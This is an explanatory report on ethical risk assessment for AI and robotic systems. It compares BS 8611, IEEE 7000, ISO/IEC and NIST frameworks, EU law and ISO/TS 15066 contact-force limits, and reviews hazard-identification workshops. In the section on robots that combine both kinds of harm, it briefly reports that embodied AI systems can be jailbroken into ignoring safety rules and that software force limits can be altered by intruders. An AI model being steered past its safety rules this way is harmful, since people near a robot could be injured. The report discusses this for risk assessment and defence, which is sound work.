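# Ethical risk assessment for AI and robotic systems: how standards find, reduce and verify ethical harms

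## What an ethical risk assessment is and where the method came from

Ethical risk assessment is a procedure for identifying ways a robot or AI system could harm people that ordinary safety engineering leaves out, judging how much each harm matters, and changing the system in response. The system's designers usually carry it out, ideally before they have built much, and repeat it as the product changes. The harms include a child believing that a toy loves her, a leak of bedroom recordings, and a hiring score that ranks one ethnic group below another. Engineers have long used the same procedure to prevent injuries such as crushed fingers and electric shocks, and nearly all of the vocabulary comes from that work.

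### The basic terms

An electric kettle illustrates the basic terms. The boiling water is a *hazard*, a potential source of harm, and a scald is the *harm*. *Risk* combines the probability of a scald with its severity, so a rare but disfiguring burn may rate about the same as a frequent but trivial one. A locking lid is a *mitigation*, and the danger that remains once it is fitted, such as from steam leaving the spout, is the *residual risk*.

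*Verification* and *validation* are easily confused. Verification means checking the kettle against its written requirements. If the specification says the lid must stay shut when the kettle tips over, a tester tips it over and checks the lid. Validation means checking that the kettle does what people need in a real kitchen. A kettle can meet its whole specification and still be too heavy, when full, for someone with arthritis to lift.

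Most of this wording comes from Guide 51, which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC wrote for people who draft safety standards. *AI Risk Management* (prEN 18228), a draft from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), uses Guide 51's definitions of hazard, risk and residual risk, and takes its definition of verification from the quality-management standard ISO 9000. Unlike Guide 51, it counts interference with fundamental rights, such as privacy, as harm, and it counts damage to property or the environment only where that damage can lead to ill health or interference with rights.

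BS 8611, the British guide to ethical hazards in robots, gives its own definitions of ethical harm, hazard and risk. Winfield and Winkle (2020) quote them in *RoboTed*, a worked assessment of an imaginary robot teddy bear. An ethical harm is whatever is likely to damage people's mental well-being or the well-being of society and the environment. Anything that could cause such harm is an ethical hazard. An ethical risk is the probability of ethical harm arising from the "frequency and severity of exposure to a hazard".

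This definition is looser than the one in Guide 51. It applies severity to the exposure rather than the harm, so a strict reader could give momentary embarrassment and lasting depression the same rating if both were equally probable. The older reading, which combines the probability of harm with its seriousness, is the sensible one, and CEN's draft standard prEN 18228 uses it. The definition of ethical harm is also very wide. Even a sad film would count, because it can compromise someone's psychological well-being for an evening.

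The British Standards Institution (BSI, 2023) holds that physical hazards imply ethical ones, and that safety features are part of ethical design, because most physical hazards can also cause fear and stress. A robot arm that swings past a worker's head every few seconds may cause him stress even if it never touches him. BS 8611 leaves the risk of the arm hitting him to the existing safety standards.

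### Two ancestors

Winfield and Winkle, both roboticists in Bristol, split a risk assessment into three stages:

1. Assessors identify and analyse the events that could cause harm.
2. They judge how serious the effect is likely to be and whether it is acceptable.
3. They decide what to do to remove or shrink the risk.

For a companion robot designed for people who live alone, the first stage might identify a risk in the robot telling its owner that it missed her. In the second, the team would estimate how many owners would believe the remark and what would happen to them when the robot broke down or the company closed the service, then decide whether a decent firm should accept that. In the third, someone rewrites the dialogue. The team then starts again, because the new dialogue may be cold enough to upset people in a different way. Winfield and Winkle want the cycle to continue throughout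 the product's life.

They trace the method to safety-critical engineering and name two standards. ISO 12100 sets out how makers of machinery assess and reduce risk, with much of the emphasis on finding hazards. ISO 14971 covers risk management for medical devices. Their influence is easy to see in newer texts. MachineBuilding.net's *BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots* (2017), a clause-by-clause account of the first edition, notes that the passage on finding hazards refers to both standards. The design clause extends the principles of ISO 12100 to every hazard, including ethical ones. prEN 18228 takes its definition of a risk management file, the dossier in which a provider keeps the records of its assessment, from ISO 14971.

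Ethical risk assessment takes its method from engineering but lacks the measurements engineers use with it. Winfield and Winkle concede, for example, that there is no agreed measure of over-trust. They also call the process subjective, and a team will find only the hazards its members think of.

The method's other source is the research ethics committee. Before a study on human volunteers begins, the committee reads the plan, weighs what the volunteers might suffer against what the researchers might learn, and can refuse permission. Winfield and Winkle regard this as ethical risk assessment under another name. They think the new step is including ethical risks in a machine's safety assessment. Most members of an ethics committee have no stake in the project, whereas an engineering team assesses its own design. BS 8611 and prEN 18228 resemble the engineering approach, while China's 2026 measures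 resemble committee review.

### From the Principles of Robotics to BS 8611

The University of the West of England's *Robot ethics to ethical robots* traces the British guide to a workshop, focusing on the role of Alan Winfield, the university's professor of robot ethics. Winfield had presented findings from two public-engagement projects to a panel of the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public funder of British science, and was then invited to co-organise a workshop with the council and its counterpart for the arts and humanities. The workshop produced the Principles of Robotics, which prompted BSI to form a working group on robot ethics. The group drafted BS 8611, which BSI published in 2016.

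The university wrote that account for a national assessment of research, which rewards departments for showing influence, so it had a motive to make the influence look as direct as possible. The link still looks sound, because MachineBuilding.net, a trade site with no such motive, also reports that the guide's clause on ethical guidelines draws on the EPSRC principles.

The first edition centred on a table of hazards. Its foreword listed "non-embodied autonomous systems" among the matters the drafters had not addressed, so it did not cover chatbots, credit-scoring programs or any other software without a body. MachineBuilding.net's reviewer called the document groundbreaking but thought parts of it read more like a draft.

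BSI's committee kept collecting information about new types of robot and the ethical problems they raised. BSI's *Robots and robotic devices*, the notice of the revision, warns that the proposed mitigations may not be sufficient for every scenario. BSI published a draft for public comment, *Robots and robotic devices* (2022), on 31 October 2022, and the 30-page second edition, *Robots and robotic devices* (2023), on 27 March 2023. The second edition revises the hazard table and the clauses on ethical guidelines and on verification and validation. BSI has withdrawn the first edition, and the current one is still about robots.

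BS 8611 is a guide, so nobody can comply with it. The foreword to the 2016 edition describes the contents as guidance and recommendations, says they should not be quoted as a specification or a code of practice, and rules out claims of compliance. The 2023 edition is still a guide, so the same reasoning applies. A company can truthfully say that it used BS 8611 to look for hazards, but a "BS 8611 compliant" label would be meaningless.

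### What force each kind of document has

A *guide* like this one makes recommendations, typically using the word "should". A *requirements standard* uses "shall" instead, which gives companies definite requirements that outsiders can check. Following it is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. IEEE 7000, a process for handling ethical concerns during system design, is a requirements standard. The IEEE, the engineers' professional body, approved it on 16 June 2021 (IEEE, 2021), and ISO and IEC then adopted the text through a fast-track procedure. According to the catalogue entry for the adopted version (ISO, 2022), the process does not include specific guidance on designing algorithms for fairness or privacy, so engineers who follow it have a disciplined way to raise questions about fairness but must still work out the answers.

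A *management system standard* also contains requirements, but they apply to an organisation and cover who is responsible, what policies exist and how managers review them. ISO/IEC 42001 is the management system standard for AI. A firm can be certified against it, and the certificate is evidence about how the firm runs its AI work and only indirectly about any one product. ISO (2025) sells the standard as a package with ISO/IEC 42005, a guide to assessing how an AI system may affect individuals, groups and society.

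*Harmonised standards* exist only in European law. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies for a standard to support a particular law. If the Commission later cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, products that conform to it have a presumption of conformity with the legal requirements it covers. A manufacturer may take another route but must then show for itself that its product meets those requirements. Citation is a separate step from publication. CEN's *EN ISO/IEC 23894* (2024) records that CEN approved ISO/IEC 23894, a guide to AI risk management, as a European standard on 12 February 2024, but a guide gives no presumption of conformity. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a quality management standard written for the EU's AI Act, had passed its formal vote by 11 June 2026 but was still listed in the catalogue as "not harmonized".

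prEN 18228 is further back. The letters "pr" mark a draft, and CEN sent this one out for comment in May 2026 with a forecast publication date of 30 March 2027. The German comment period, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), ended only on 11 November. For the moment the draft has no legal effect at all, however often consultants cite it.

A *regulation*, such as the AI Act, is compulsory. China's measures on AI ethics review are harder to classify, partly because of translation. Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) calls them a trial guideline, while Digital Policy Alert's *Measures for AI Science and Technology Ethics Review and Services (Trial)* (2026) uses the word "measures" and dates their adoption by ten government departments to 20 March. The measures go beyond advice. According to Digital Watch's *China sets trial ethics rules for AI science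 and technology activities*, universities, hospitals and companies that do AI research and development are responsible for their own internal ethics review and should set up committees for it.

A method published by an official body can also lack legal force. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has a treaty on AI that binds the states that join it. It also has HUDERIA, a method for assessing how AI systems affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) says the method has no legal effect, even as an aid to interpreting the treaty.

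### Whose risk: ISO/IEC 23894 and the NIST framework

Two of the best-known AI frameworks come from a different branch of risk management. One is ISO/IEC 23894 (ISO/IEC, 2023), which is for organisations that develop, produce, deploy or use AI. It adapts ISO 31000, the general risk management standard for organisations of every kind. According to a summary by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, the clauses on the organisation's framework and on its processes each build on the matching clause of ISO 31000. Annexes list common objectives and sources of risk, and map the risk management process onto the life cycle of an AI system.

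The choice of parent standard matters because ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and those objectives are the organisation's own. If a bank's lending model turns down too many women, under ISO 31000 the bank faces a risk of fines and bad press, while under Guide 51 the women face the risk. A bank can reach much the same result under ISO 31000 by including fairness among its objectives, but that depends on the bank. prEN 18228 excludes "risk faced by organizations" from its scope.

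The *AI Risk Management Framework*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released for voluntary use on 26 January 2023, covers risks to individuals, organisations and society. It divides the work into four functions called govern, map, measure and manage. The last three correspond roughly to the three stages of a safety assessment, and governing covers the policies and responsibilities around them. NIST added a profile in July 2024 with risks and suggested actions specific to generative AI, and a concept note in April 2026 for another profile on critical infrastructure. Version 1.0 of the framework is now under revision.

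The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Framework | Issuer and date | What the assessor examines | Force | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BS 8611 | BSI, 2016; second edition March 2023 | Ethical hazards of robots | Guide; no claims of compliance | Current |
| IEEE 7000 | IEEE, June 2021; ISO/IEC adoption November 2022 | Ethical concerns during system design | Voluntary process standard | Active; no revision project |
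| ISO/IEC 23894 | ISO/IEC, 2023 | AI risk as an organisation manages it | Guide | Published; European adoption February 2024 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO/IEC, 2023 | An organisation's management of AI | Voluntary requirements; certification possible | Published |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | ISO/IEC, May 2025 | Effects of an AI system on people and society | Guide | Published |
| NIST AI RMF 1.0 | NIST, January 2023 | Risks to individuals, organisations and society | Voluntary | Under revision |
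| prEN 18228 | CEN and CENELEC, draft of May 2026 | Risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | None yet; presumption of conformity if cited | Draft; publication forecast for March 2027 |
| HUDERIA | Council of Europe, February 2025 (method) and February 2026 (model) | Effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Non-binding guidance | Approved |
| China's ethics review measures | Ten government departments, March 2026 | AI research and development activities | Government measures with duties for organisations | On trial |

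## How physical harm differs from psychological, informational and social harm

Engineers developed risk assessment for accidents such as a robot arm pinning a worker's hand against a table. Such an accident happens at a particular moment to an identifiable person. The force of the arm causes the injury, and below some level of force the hand would not be hurt. A team that knows this can set a force limit, test the robot against it and change the design until the robot passes.

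Psychological, informational and social harms are usually harder to assess than physical harm, because it can be hard to establish when the harm happened, who suffered it, what caused it or how much is too much. Psychological harm affects a person's mental health or emotional well-being. Informational harm comes through data, content or automated decisions, as when a clinic leaks its patients' records. Social harm damages relations between people or the standing of a group.

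### Force limits for robots that work beside people

Some factory robots share a workspace with people, with no fence between them. In 2016 ISO published a technical specification for them, ISO/TS 15066, with limits on how hard a robot may press or strike each part of the body. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guidance sheet from Germany's statutory accident insurers, prints the limits, which are in newtons (N). Some of them are:

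| Body region | Limit when the robot clamps the body | Limit for a brief bump |
|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | No higher allowance |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 220 N |
| Skull and forehead | 130 N | No higher allowance |
| Hands and fingers | 140 N | 280 N |
| Neck | 150 N | 300 N |
| Thighs and knees | 220 N | 440 N |

A force of 65 newtons is roughly the weight of a 6.6-kilogram object, and 220 newtons that of a 22-kilogram one. The sheet also limits pressure, because a sharp edge can hurt at a force that would be harmless from a padded surface. A robot fails if it exceeds either the force limit or the pressure limit. The pressure limit is 300 newtons per square centimetre for the pad of the dominant forefinger, but only 110 for the temple.

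To check a robot, a tester fixes a measuring device where the worker's hand would be and lets the robot hit or squeeze it. A spring in the device imitates the stiffness of the body. If the reading is too high, the engineer normally lowers the robot's force and speed settings. If the pressure is still too high, the engineer pads the gripper or gives it larger surfaces.

The evidence for the ISO pressure and force limits is weaker than their precision suggests. For the pressure limits, researchers measured the pressure at which 100 people began to feel pain, and set each limit at the third quartile of the results. Read literally, that means about three-quarters of the subjects had already begun to feel pain at the limit. The force limits came from a review of 180 published sources and are meant to keep any injury below the lowest grade on a standard injury scale. Behrens and Zimmermann (2021),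 in *Determination of Biomechanical Corridors for the Evaluation of Mechanical Hazards*, objected that the ISO limits came from a literature survey and had never been verified on human subjects. That objection seems right for the force limits but not for the pressure limits.

An experiment could also answer the objection. Between 2015 and 2019, the German research institute Fraunhofer IFF tested more than 100 people with a pendulum and a pressing device, and calculated new limits for all 29 body locations in the specification. Other researchers can check any of these limits, such as the one for the shin, by taking their own measurements.

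ISO (2025) has since moved most of the specification into ISO 10218-2, its safety standard for industrial robot applications. The contact limits are now in an informative annex, so they are guidance, not requirements. The standard applies only to workplaces where the people near the robot are working adults and the public has little or no access, so its limits do not cover a child in a shop or a frail patient in a care home. ISO also avoids the term "collaborative robot" because safety depends on the whole application, including whether the robot's arm carries a sponge or a blade.

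DGUV's sheet lists hazards that set these workplaces apart from other machine workplaces, including being clamped with no way to get free and "psychical hazard". It gives a page of limits for clamping but no number for the psychological hazard.

### What changes with other kinds of harm

Assessors can measure the force of a factory robot's impact in newtons, but they have no equivalent unit for damage to a reputation. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) maps real incidents and sorts harms into twelve categories, from reputational to environmental, of which physical harm is only one.

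A widower might talk to a companion robot for three hours a day. The maker can count the hours and give him a loneliness questionnaire, but neither result shows whether the robot comforts him or has replaced his friends. Over-trust poses the same problem, even though researchers can produce it in experiments.

Discrimination is easier to measure. An analyst can calculate how much more often a hiring program rejects women than men, but people disagree about how large a gap is acceptable and what might justify one. According to StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management*, the European draft standard requires providers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels. A maker of hiring software therefore has to choose a limit and defend it, whereas a robot maker can look up the limit of 140 newtons.

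Psychological harm can also take longer to appear than physical harm. The EU's AI Act bans certain manipulative systems if they cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, explain what counts as significant harm. The Commission observes that physical harm is in many cases immediate, while psychological harm may build up unnoticed and is harder to measure. Its example is a companionship app that imitates human emotion and makes users dependent, with suicidal behaviour among the possible results. A two-week trial before launch would probably miss harm that develops this gradually.

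Some physical injuries also develop slowly. Noise can damage hearing over years, but an engineer can measure the noise today and predict the damage. Engineers have no comparable way to measure a machine's displays of affection and predict the harm they might cause.

Delay also makes the cause harder to identify. Investigators don't need to know about someone's home life to explain a crushed hand. But if a man becomes depressed after six months of using a chatbot, the cause may be the chatbot, or it may be that he lost his job in the fourth month. The Commission accepts that a provider may be unable to foresee depression brought on by events outside the system.

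A harm may also be spread across so many people that each is barely affected. *ECHO* (2025), a framework for anticipating AI harms, uses the term "quality-of-service harms" for cases where a system works worse for people because of characteristics such as race, gender or disability. If a voice assistant mishears one regional accent slightly more often than others, and each speaker loses five seconds a day as a result, two million speakers together lose about 2,800 hours a day. An assessor who judges the harm by its effect on any one person will rate it as negligible.

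The Commission considers how many people are affected when it judges whether harm is significant, but it also requires the effect on each person to be material. On that reading, harm would not be significant however many people lost five seconds each. This threshold is sensible for banning a product, but in an ordinary risk assessment it would leave out most of what goes wrong with widely used software.

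People also differ in what hurts them. A hospital robot that calls patients by their first names may please one and offend another, and a joke that works in one country may be an insult in another. *BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots* notes that validating a robot's ethics could well produce different outcomes with different users. Pain thresholds vary too, but they lie on a single scale, so a standards committee can pick a percentile and protect most people. A committee can't set a limit for offence this way, because no single scale of offence holds across ages and cultures.

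The Commission starts with the effect on an "average" individual in the group a system targets. It concedes that this approach may fail where a system tailors its manipulation to each person, and would then let authorities look at specific individuals. It also accepts that harm which is minor for most people may be unacceptable for children. Both concessions seem right, but they make it harder to judge the harm with one test before launch.

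Many victims of psychological, informational and social harm never use the system that causes it. Someone can make a sexual deepfake of a woman who has never used an image generator, and the Commission adds that such fakes may also harm other people who share the victim's ethnic origin or gender. The same generator may draw every surgeon as a man. *ECHO* calls this a representational harm, one that reinforces stereotypes, demeans groups or erases their identities. Robots can also injure bystanders in a factory, but an engineer can mark a robot's reach on the floor and see who might walk into it. It is much harder to work out whom an image will affect. A company that recruits only its customers for tests will miss people who are harmed without using the system.

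Finally, some victims do not know that they have been harmed. The Commission describes subliminal techniques that influence people who are unaware of the influence, how it works or how it affects their decisions. A more ordinary example is a job applicant rejected because of a biased score. She assumes that someone better applied and does not complain, so a company that relies on complaints will record her case as a success. Finding the harm requires comparing the results of many applicants, and she does not have access to that data.

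### Whether software errors can be undone

Gong Ke, a member of the AI subcommittee of China's national science and technology ethics committee, argues that there is no room for error in the physical world. An algorithm's misjudgement can perhaps be rolled back in a software system, he says, but in a robot it may become an irreversible physical action. Liu Yin (刘垠, 2026) quotes him on the subcommittee's new ethics guideline for robot research and development in *释放机器人创新潜能 守住人类安全底线*, an article for China's *Science and Technology Daily*.

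He is right about the clearest cases. Surgeons cannot always restore an injured hand the way a programmer can restore yesterday's version of a file. Irreversible harm also deserves extra weight. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, already requires the Commission to consider how reversible a harm is when it decides which categories of machine need stricter checks.

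Correcting a software failure does not always undo the harm it caused. If thieves copy a database of fingerprints, the company can fix the security hole and delete the database, but the thieves will still have the fingerprints, which customers cannot change as they could a stolen password. If a program wrongly refuses a family's housing benefit, an official can reverse the decision five months later and pay everything owed. By then, the family may have lost the flat, borrowed at a ruinous rate and moved the children to another school.

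Many physical errors are easy to correct. A warehouse robot that leaves a box on the wrong shelf can move it to the right one. Bruises heal, and the Commission's guidelines class them as minor harm.

The deciding factor is whether an error has had consequences outside the machine. A mistaken refusal letter can be deleted without harm while it is still a draft on a server, but once it has arrived and the landlord has acted on it, the error has affected the physical world, just as dropping a girder does.

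Gong's argument is more convincing as a point about time. A robot arm's error can injure someone in a fraction of a second, before anyone can step in, whereas a clerk in a benefits office may have days to catch a mistake. That is a good reason to give robots automatic force limits and benefit claimants a fast appeal. But one faulty software update can refuse thousands of claims before anybody notices the pattern. Gong also hedges his claim with "perhaps" and "may". Those words are easily lost when people repeat the claim, and a team that dropped them would rate every data breach as reversible and therefore mild.

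### Robots combine both kinds

A robot can injure people as other machines do, and it can also wrong them in the ways a computer can. Sometimes the same part affects both risks. A home robot's camera travels into the bedroom and the bathroom, unlike a security camera fixed to a wall, and it records visitors who never agreed to it. But the robot may need that camera to avoid running into a toddler, so removing it to protect the family's privacy could make a collision more likely. A team that assessed only injuries would recommend more sensors, and one that assessed only privacy would recommend fewer, so the same team needs to consider both.

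Fear is another mixed case. If a robot arm stops ten centimetres short of a worker's face, it exerts no force on him and the robot passes its contact test, but he may dread the next shift. This is why BS 8611 calls for assessing *perceived* harm. Lower force limits would not help him, but a slower approach or a signal showing where the arm is about to go might.

An attack on software can also cause physical injury. *Embodied AI* (2025), a policy paper on AI systems with bodies, reports that commercially available four-legged robots and driving assistants are vulnerable to the same *jailbreaking* as language models, in which an attacker uses prompts to make the model ignore its safety rules. A jailbroken chatbot can produce forbidden text, but a jailbroken robot can also move dangerously because the model controls its motors. Conventional factory robots are vulnerable to attack too, because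 their force and speed limits are usually set in software. If an intruder changes those settings, earlier measurements of the robot's force and speed no longer apply.

Safety engineers, who once dealt mainly with mechanical problems such as worn brakes, now also have to consider cybersecurity. Under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers must design control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties. They must also protect critical software against corruption, and the machine must collect evidence of any intervention in that software. ISO added cybersecurity requirements to ISO 10218-2 in the 2025 edition.

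One kind of harm can also lead to another with no attacker involved. The Commission's example is addictive design, which may cause anxiety and depression, and then insomnia and other physical illness. An injury can likewise cause psychological trauma. A team that lists and scores each harm separately may miss their combined effect.

### Where the documents draw the line

The 2016 edition of BS 8611 did not address systems without a physical body. It therefore applied to a chatbot inside a teddy bear but not to the same chatbot on a phone, even if both used the same script with the same lonely child. The toy's body may make some difference to the psychological harm, but surely not enough to justify treating the two products so differently. BSI's *BS 8611:2023* (2023) describes ethical hazards as broader than physical ones because they also include psychological and social hazards, but its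 subject is still robots.

The Machinery Regulation starts with bodily safety but also covers some psychological harm. It will replace the current Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe. Manufacturers must eliminate the operator's "physical and psychological stress" or reduce it to the minimum possible. The methods listed include not letting the machine set the pace of work and not requiring long periods of concentrated monitoring. Where relevant, machines that adapt their own behaviour must also indicate to operators what they will do and why. A separate passage on moving parts requires designers to consider the stress that people may feel when sharing a space or interacting with a machine.

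These are real duties, but they set no threshold. Two manufacturers could disagree about whether a robot causes the minimum possible stress, and no pendulum test would settle the disagreement. Standards may narrow this gap. CEN-CENELEC's *Signed, sealed, delivered* reports that the formal request for standards under the regulation covers psychological stress and cognitive workload, which the European Trade Union Confederation welcomed. The regulation's stated aim is still health and safety, with some protection for animals, property and the environment. If a robot secretly films staff without causing them stress, the matter falls mostly under other laws.

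The AI Act considers physical and non-physical harm together. Its fifth recital, in the text from the Council of the European Union, describes harm as material or immaterial, "including physical, psychological, societal or economic harm". prEN 18228 similarly uses one risk management process for health, safety and fundamental rights.

For machinery, however, lawmakers partly separated them again in 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July, moved machines out of the AI Act's full set of high-risk requirements to spare manufacturers two overlapping regimes. Under its recitals, the Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

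EDRi's *AI Omnibus deal* argues that machinery law may deal with physical safety, but that lawmakers did not write it with all the dangers of AI, or all the threats to people's rights, in mind. It points to AI in machinery that affects the pace of work, the allocation of tasks and the monitoring of workers. EDRi campaigns for digital rights and so has a cause to advance, but its concern is reasonable. The recital promises protection consistent with the AI Act, yet it describes what the Commission must add as "essential health and safety requirements". How the Commission drafts these requirements will determine whether a warehouse robot that ranks workers by speed gets the same scrutiny as before.

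The table compares the kinds of harm as an assessor would typically meet them.

| Kind of harm | Measure | Victim | Timing | Reversibility | Usable evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | Force, pressure, noise; agreed limits in some settings | Usually obvious; bystanders are within the machine's reach | Usually immediate, though some injuries build up | Bruises heal; amputation and death are permanent | Instrument readings, accident records |
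| Psychological | Questionnaires, hours of use; no agreed threshold | Differs from person to person; may not recognise the harm | Fear is immediate; dependence can take months | Fear may fade; trauma and dependence can last | Long studies of users, interviews, clinical reports |
| Informational | Records leaked, error rates, gaps between groups; acceptable level in dispute | Anyone in the data, including non-users; often unaware | A leak or decision takes an instant; the effects may come years later | Officials can correct a decision; nobody can recall copied data | Access logs, comparison of outcomes across groups, appeals |
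| Social | Surveys and group statistics; hard to trace to one system | Whole groups, including people who never used the system | Often years | Slow and uncertain | Comparisons over time or between places, consultation with the groups concerned |

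## How ethical hazards are found

A team has to identify a hazard before it can rate or reduce it. Engineers can use decades of accident records to find hazards in machinery. The designers of a companion robot or a hiring program have much less evidence, since the people their system harms may not realise it and may not even be its users. These designers can start with a list of hazards that others have compiled, a workshop, the values of the people the system will affect, or the ways someone might use it. Many projects combine these approaches.

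### A list of hazards: BS 8611

BS 8611 contains the best-known list of ethical hazards for robots. The 2016 edition groups ethical issues under four headings: societal, application, commercial and financial, and environmental. Its table of examples is four pages long, according to *BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots*, and has five columns for the ethical hazard, the ethical risk, a mitigation, a comment, and a way to verify or validate the mitigation.

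One row of the table covers a robot that trusts the wrong person, with the risk that somebody controls it badly or maliciously. The proposed mitigation is a model of appropriate human control. According to the comment, designers should design the robot to reach a safe state with respect to any other tasks it is carrying out. The last column lists software verification and expert guidance.

A list of hazards helps a team find those it might miss when working from memory. Discussions of trust in robots are mostly about people who trust the machine too much, so a team could easily overlook a robot that obeys people too readily. For example, if a hospital's delivery robot obeys anyone who touches its screen, a visitor could send a trolley of medicines to the car park. The robot needs some way to tell a nurse from a visitor, and it should not stop in front of a fire door when it refuses an order.

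BSI wrote the guide for designers, managers, operators and systems integrators, who go through the rows of its table, keep the ones that fit their robot and adapt the mitigations. Under the guide, they should also consider which groups of people or animals a new robot is likely to affect. The guide gives 16 examples of organisations that can help developers engage with the public, but a team can complete the table without speaking to any of these people or organisations.

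Robots that learn need to be assessed for ethical hazards more than once, because an assessment finished before launch doesn't cover what they learn later. Two robots that were identical when they left the factory may learn different things and come to pose different risks. Under BS 8611, designers and operators should therefore have a way to identify such changes in each robot.

The 2023 edition updated the table so that users could "better identify ethical risks" (BSI, 2023), but BSI's announcement does not specify which rows changed. *X-HAZOP* (Menon, Rainer and colleagues, 2025) matches its own findings to the edition's hazards, which include deception, robot addiction, dehumanisation, loss of human autonomy and lack of respect for cultural diversity.

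They also complain that the standard stresses the importance of identifying hazards but doesn't describe a process for doing it. This is a little harsh, because the standard has a subclause on identification, but a reader does learn more from BS 8611 about what to look for than about how to look. Its list of hazards will also become outdated, and it is about robots. Menon and Rainer (2025), in *Identifying Ethical Hazards in Safety-Critical Systems*, find little in it about how the hazards might carry over to other safety-critical systems.

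Some checklists give much less guidance than BS 8611, which lists a mitigation and a check for each hazard. Zhou and Chen (2025), in *E-LENS*, criticise the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, which a European Commission expert group published in 2020, because most of its questions need only a yes or a no and lead to no further advice. But the BS 8611 table also has no safeguard against a team hastily deciding that a hazard does not apply.

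### Workshops: the ethics canvas and guide words

An ethics canvas is a worksheet of questions that a group answers together. The questions cover whom a product will affect and how, what could follow if the product fails or someone misuses it, and what the team might do about it. The worksheet doesn't list hazards, so the group has to identify them itself. *Applying Ethical Canvas For HRI Applications* (2020) explains that the canvas appeals to robot researchers because codes of ethics set out an overall framework but give limited practical help with designing, planning and running a particular study.

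In *Ethical assessment of a hospital disinfection robot*, McGinn, Scott and colleagues (2023) assessed a robot that was going into the radiology department of a European hospital, first with a canvas and then with BS 8611. Using the canvas, they found 49 distinct ways the robot was likely to affect the main stakeholders and 11 ways failure or misuse could affect the department's service. From these they identified eight mitigations. Using BS 8611's risk assessment, they then found nine risks that they considered highly likely to occur and proposed eight more mitigations.

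An impact can be good, such as sparing a cleaner a tedious job, so the 49 items cannot be counted as 49 hazards, and comparing them with the nine does not show that the canvas is five times as sensitive. Good impacts need no remedy and several impacts may share one, so it is not a failing that 60 items led to only eight measures. It is more interesting that the team still found eight further measures to propose after filling in the canvas. Either BS 8611 drew attention to matters that the open discussion had missed, or it prompted the team to act on matters it had already noticed.

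McGinn and colleagues regard the two tools as complementary, describing the canvas as bottom-up and subjective and BS 8611 as broader, more top-down and more objective. "Objective" seems generous, since the same team decided how likely each risk was. Because that team used both tools in a fixed order, the study also cannot show what BS 8611 would have found alone. The authors had interests of their own. One was Alan Winfield, whose work helped bring about BS 8611. *Exploring the Applicability of Robot-Assisted UV Disinfection in Radiology* (McGinn, Scott and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper on the same kind of robot, lists Akara Robotics, a Dublin company, among its affiliations.

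The counts are of measures that the team identified or proposed, so they don't show what changed in the robot. A proposal might lead to a redesigned sensor, but it might equally lead to something that leaves the robot unchanged, such as a sign on the door or an hour of staff training.

Another kind of workshop borrows from hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP), an established safety assessment method. In a chemical plant, engineers apply a set of *guide words* to each pipe and valve, asking what happens if there is *more* flow than intended, or *less*, or if it arrives *late*. Menon and colleagues adapted the method to ethics as EHAZOP, with eight guide words: more, less, early, late, opposite, different, in addition and never. Participants apply each word to what the robot does, its physical design and its degree of autonomy, and compare the result with what the user expects. If the robot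 reminds a man to take his pills, participants use "never" to ask what happens when he relies on a reminder that does not come.

Menon and colleagues ran two of these workshops. Five university researchers assessed ARI, a humanoid robot with a touchscreen, and thirteen students aged 13 to 17 at a girls' school assessed Pepper, a smaller humanoid. Both groups were given the same three functions: reminding a user to take medication, offering a video call to a relative when the user seems lonely, and suggesting stretching exercises after a long period without movement. Time ran short, so each group covered only some of the functions and guide words.

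The combined results fill a table of 16 entries. In one, a user believes that the robot is monitoring her when it is not, which could matter a great deal if she falls. Three of the hazards do not appear in BS 8611:2023:

- *Erosion of confidence*: a user whom the robot keeps telling that she is lonely begins to doubt her own feelings.
- *Cultural flattening*: a user from a culture that values stillness comes to think he ought to be moving about, and gradually loses touch with his own tradition.
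- *Lack of associative control*: the robot offers company only as a cure for a bad mood, so the user starts to connect seeing people with feeling bad.

These hazards are subtle, and a designer could address each of them. Whether they are new depends partly on how finely one categorises hazards. Menon and colleagues relate cultural flattening to the lack of respect for cultural diversity that BS 8611 already lists, and erosion of confidence could be classed as a loss of autonomy.

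The guide words prompt participants to look for gaps between what the robot does and what the user expects, so they can miss harms that involve no such gap. For example, a widow may ask for a robot that flatters her, get one, and stop seeing her friends, without the robot doing anything early, late or opposite. The guide words can also miss harms to people who have no expectations of the robot, such as a plumber it films in the widow's kitchen. Participants did find robot addiction and loss of privacy, so a good group can identify hazards that the guide words don't point to. They reported that the discussion after the guide words was the most useful part, which suggests that the words serve mainly to start discussion.

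### Values: IEEE 7000

The IEEE 7000 process, which ISO and IEC also publish as ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000, begins before much of the system exists. Spiekermann and Winkler (2022) describe it in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000™*. Spiekermann was vice-chair of the group that wrote the standard, and Winkler was a member. The process looks for good effects as well as bad ones. It treats a harm as a negative value, such as dishonesty or exclusion, that the system might bring about.

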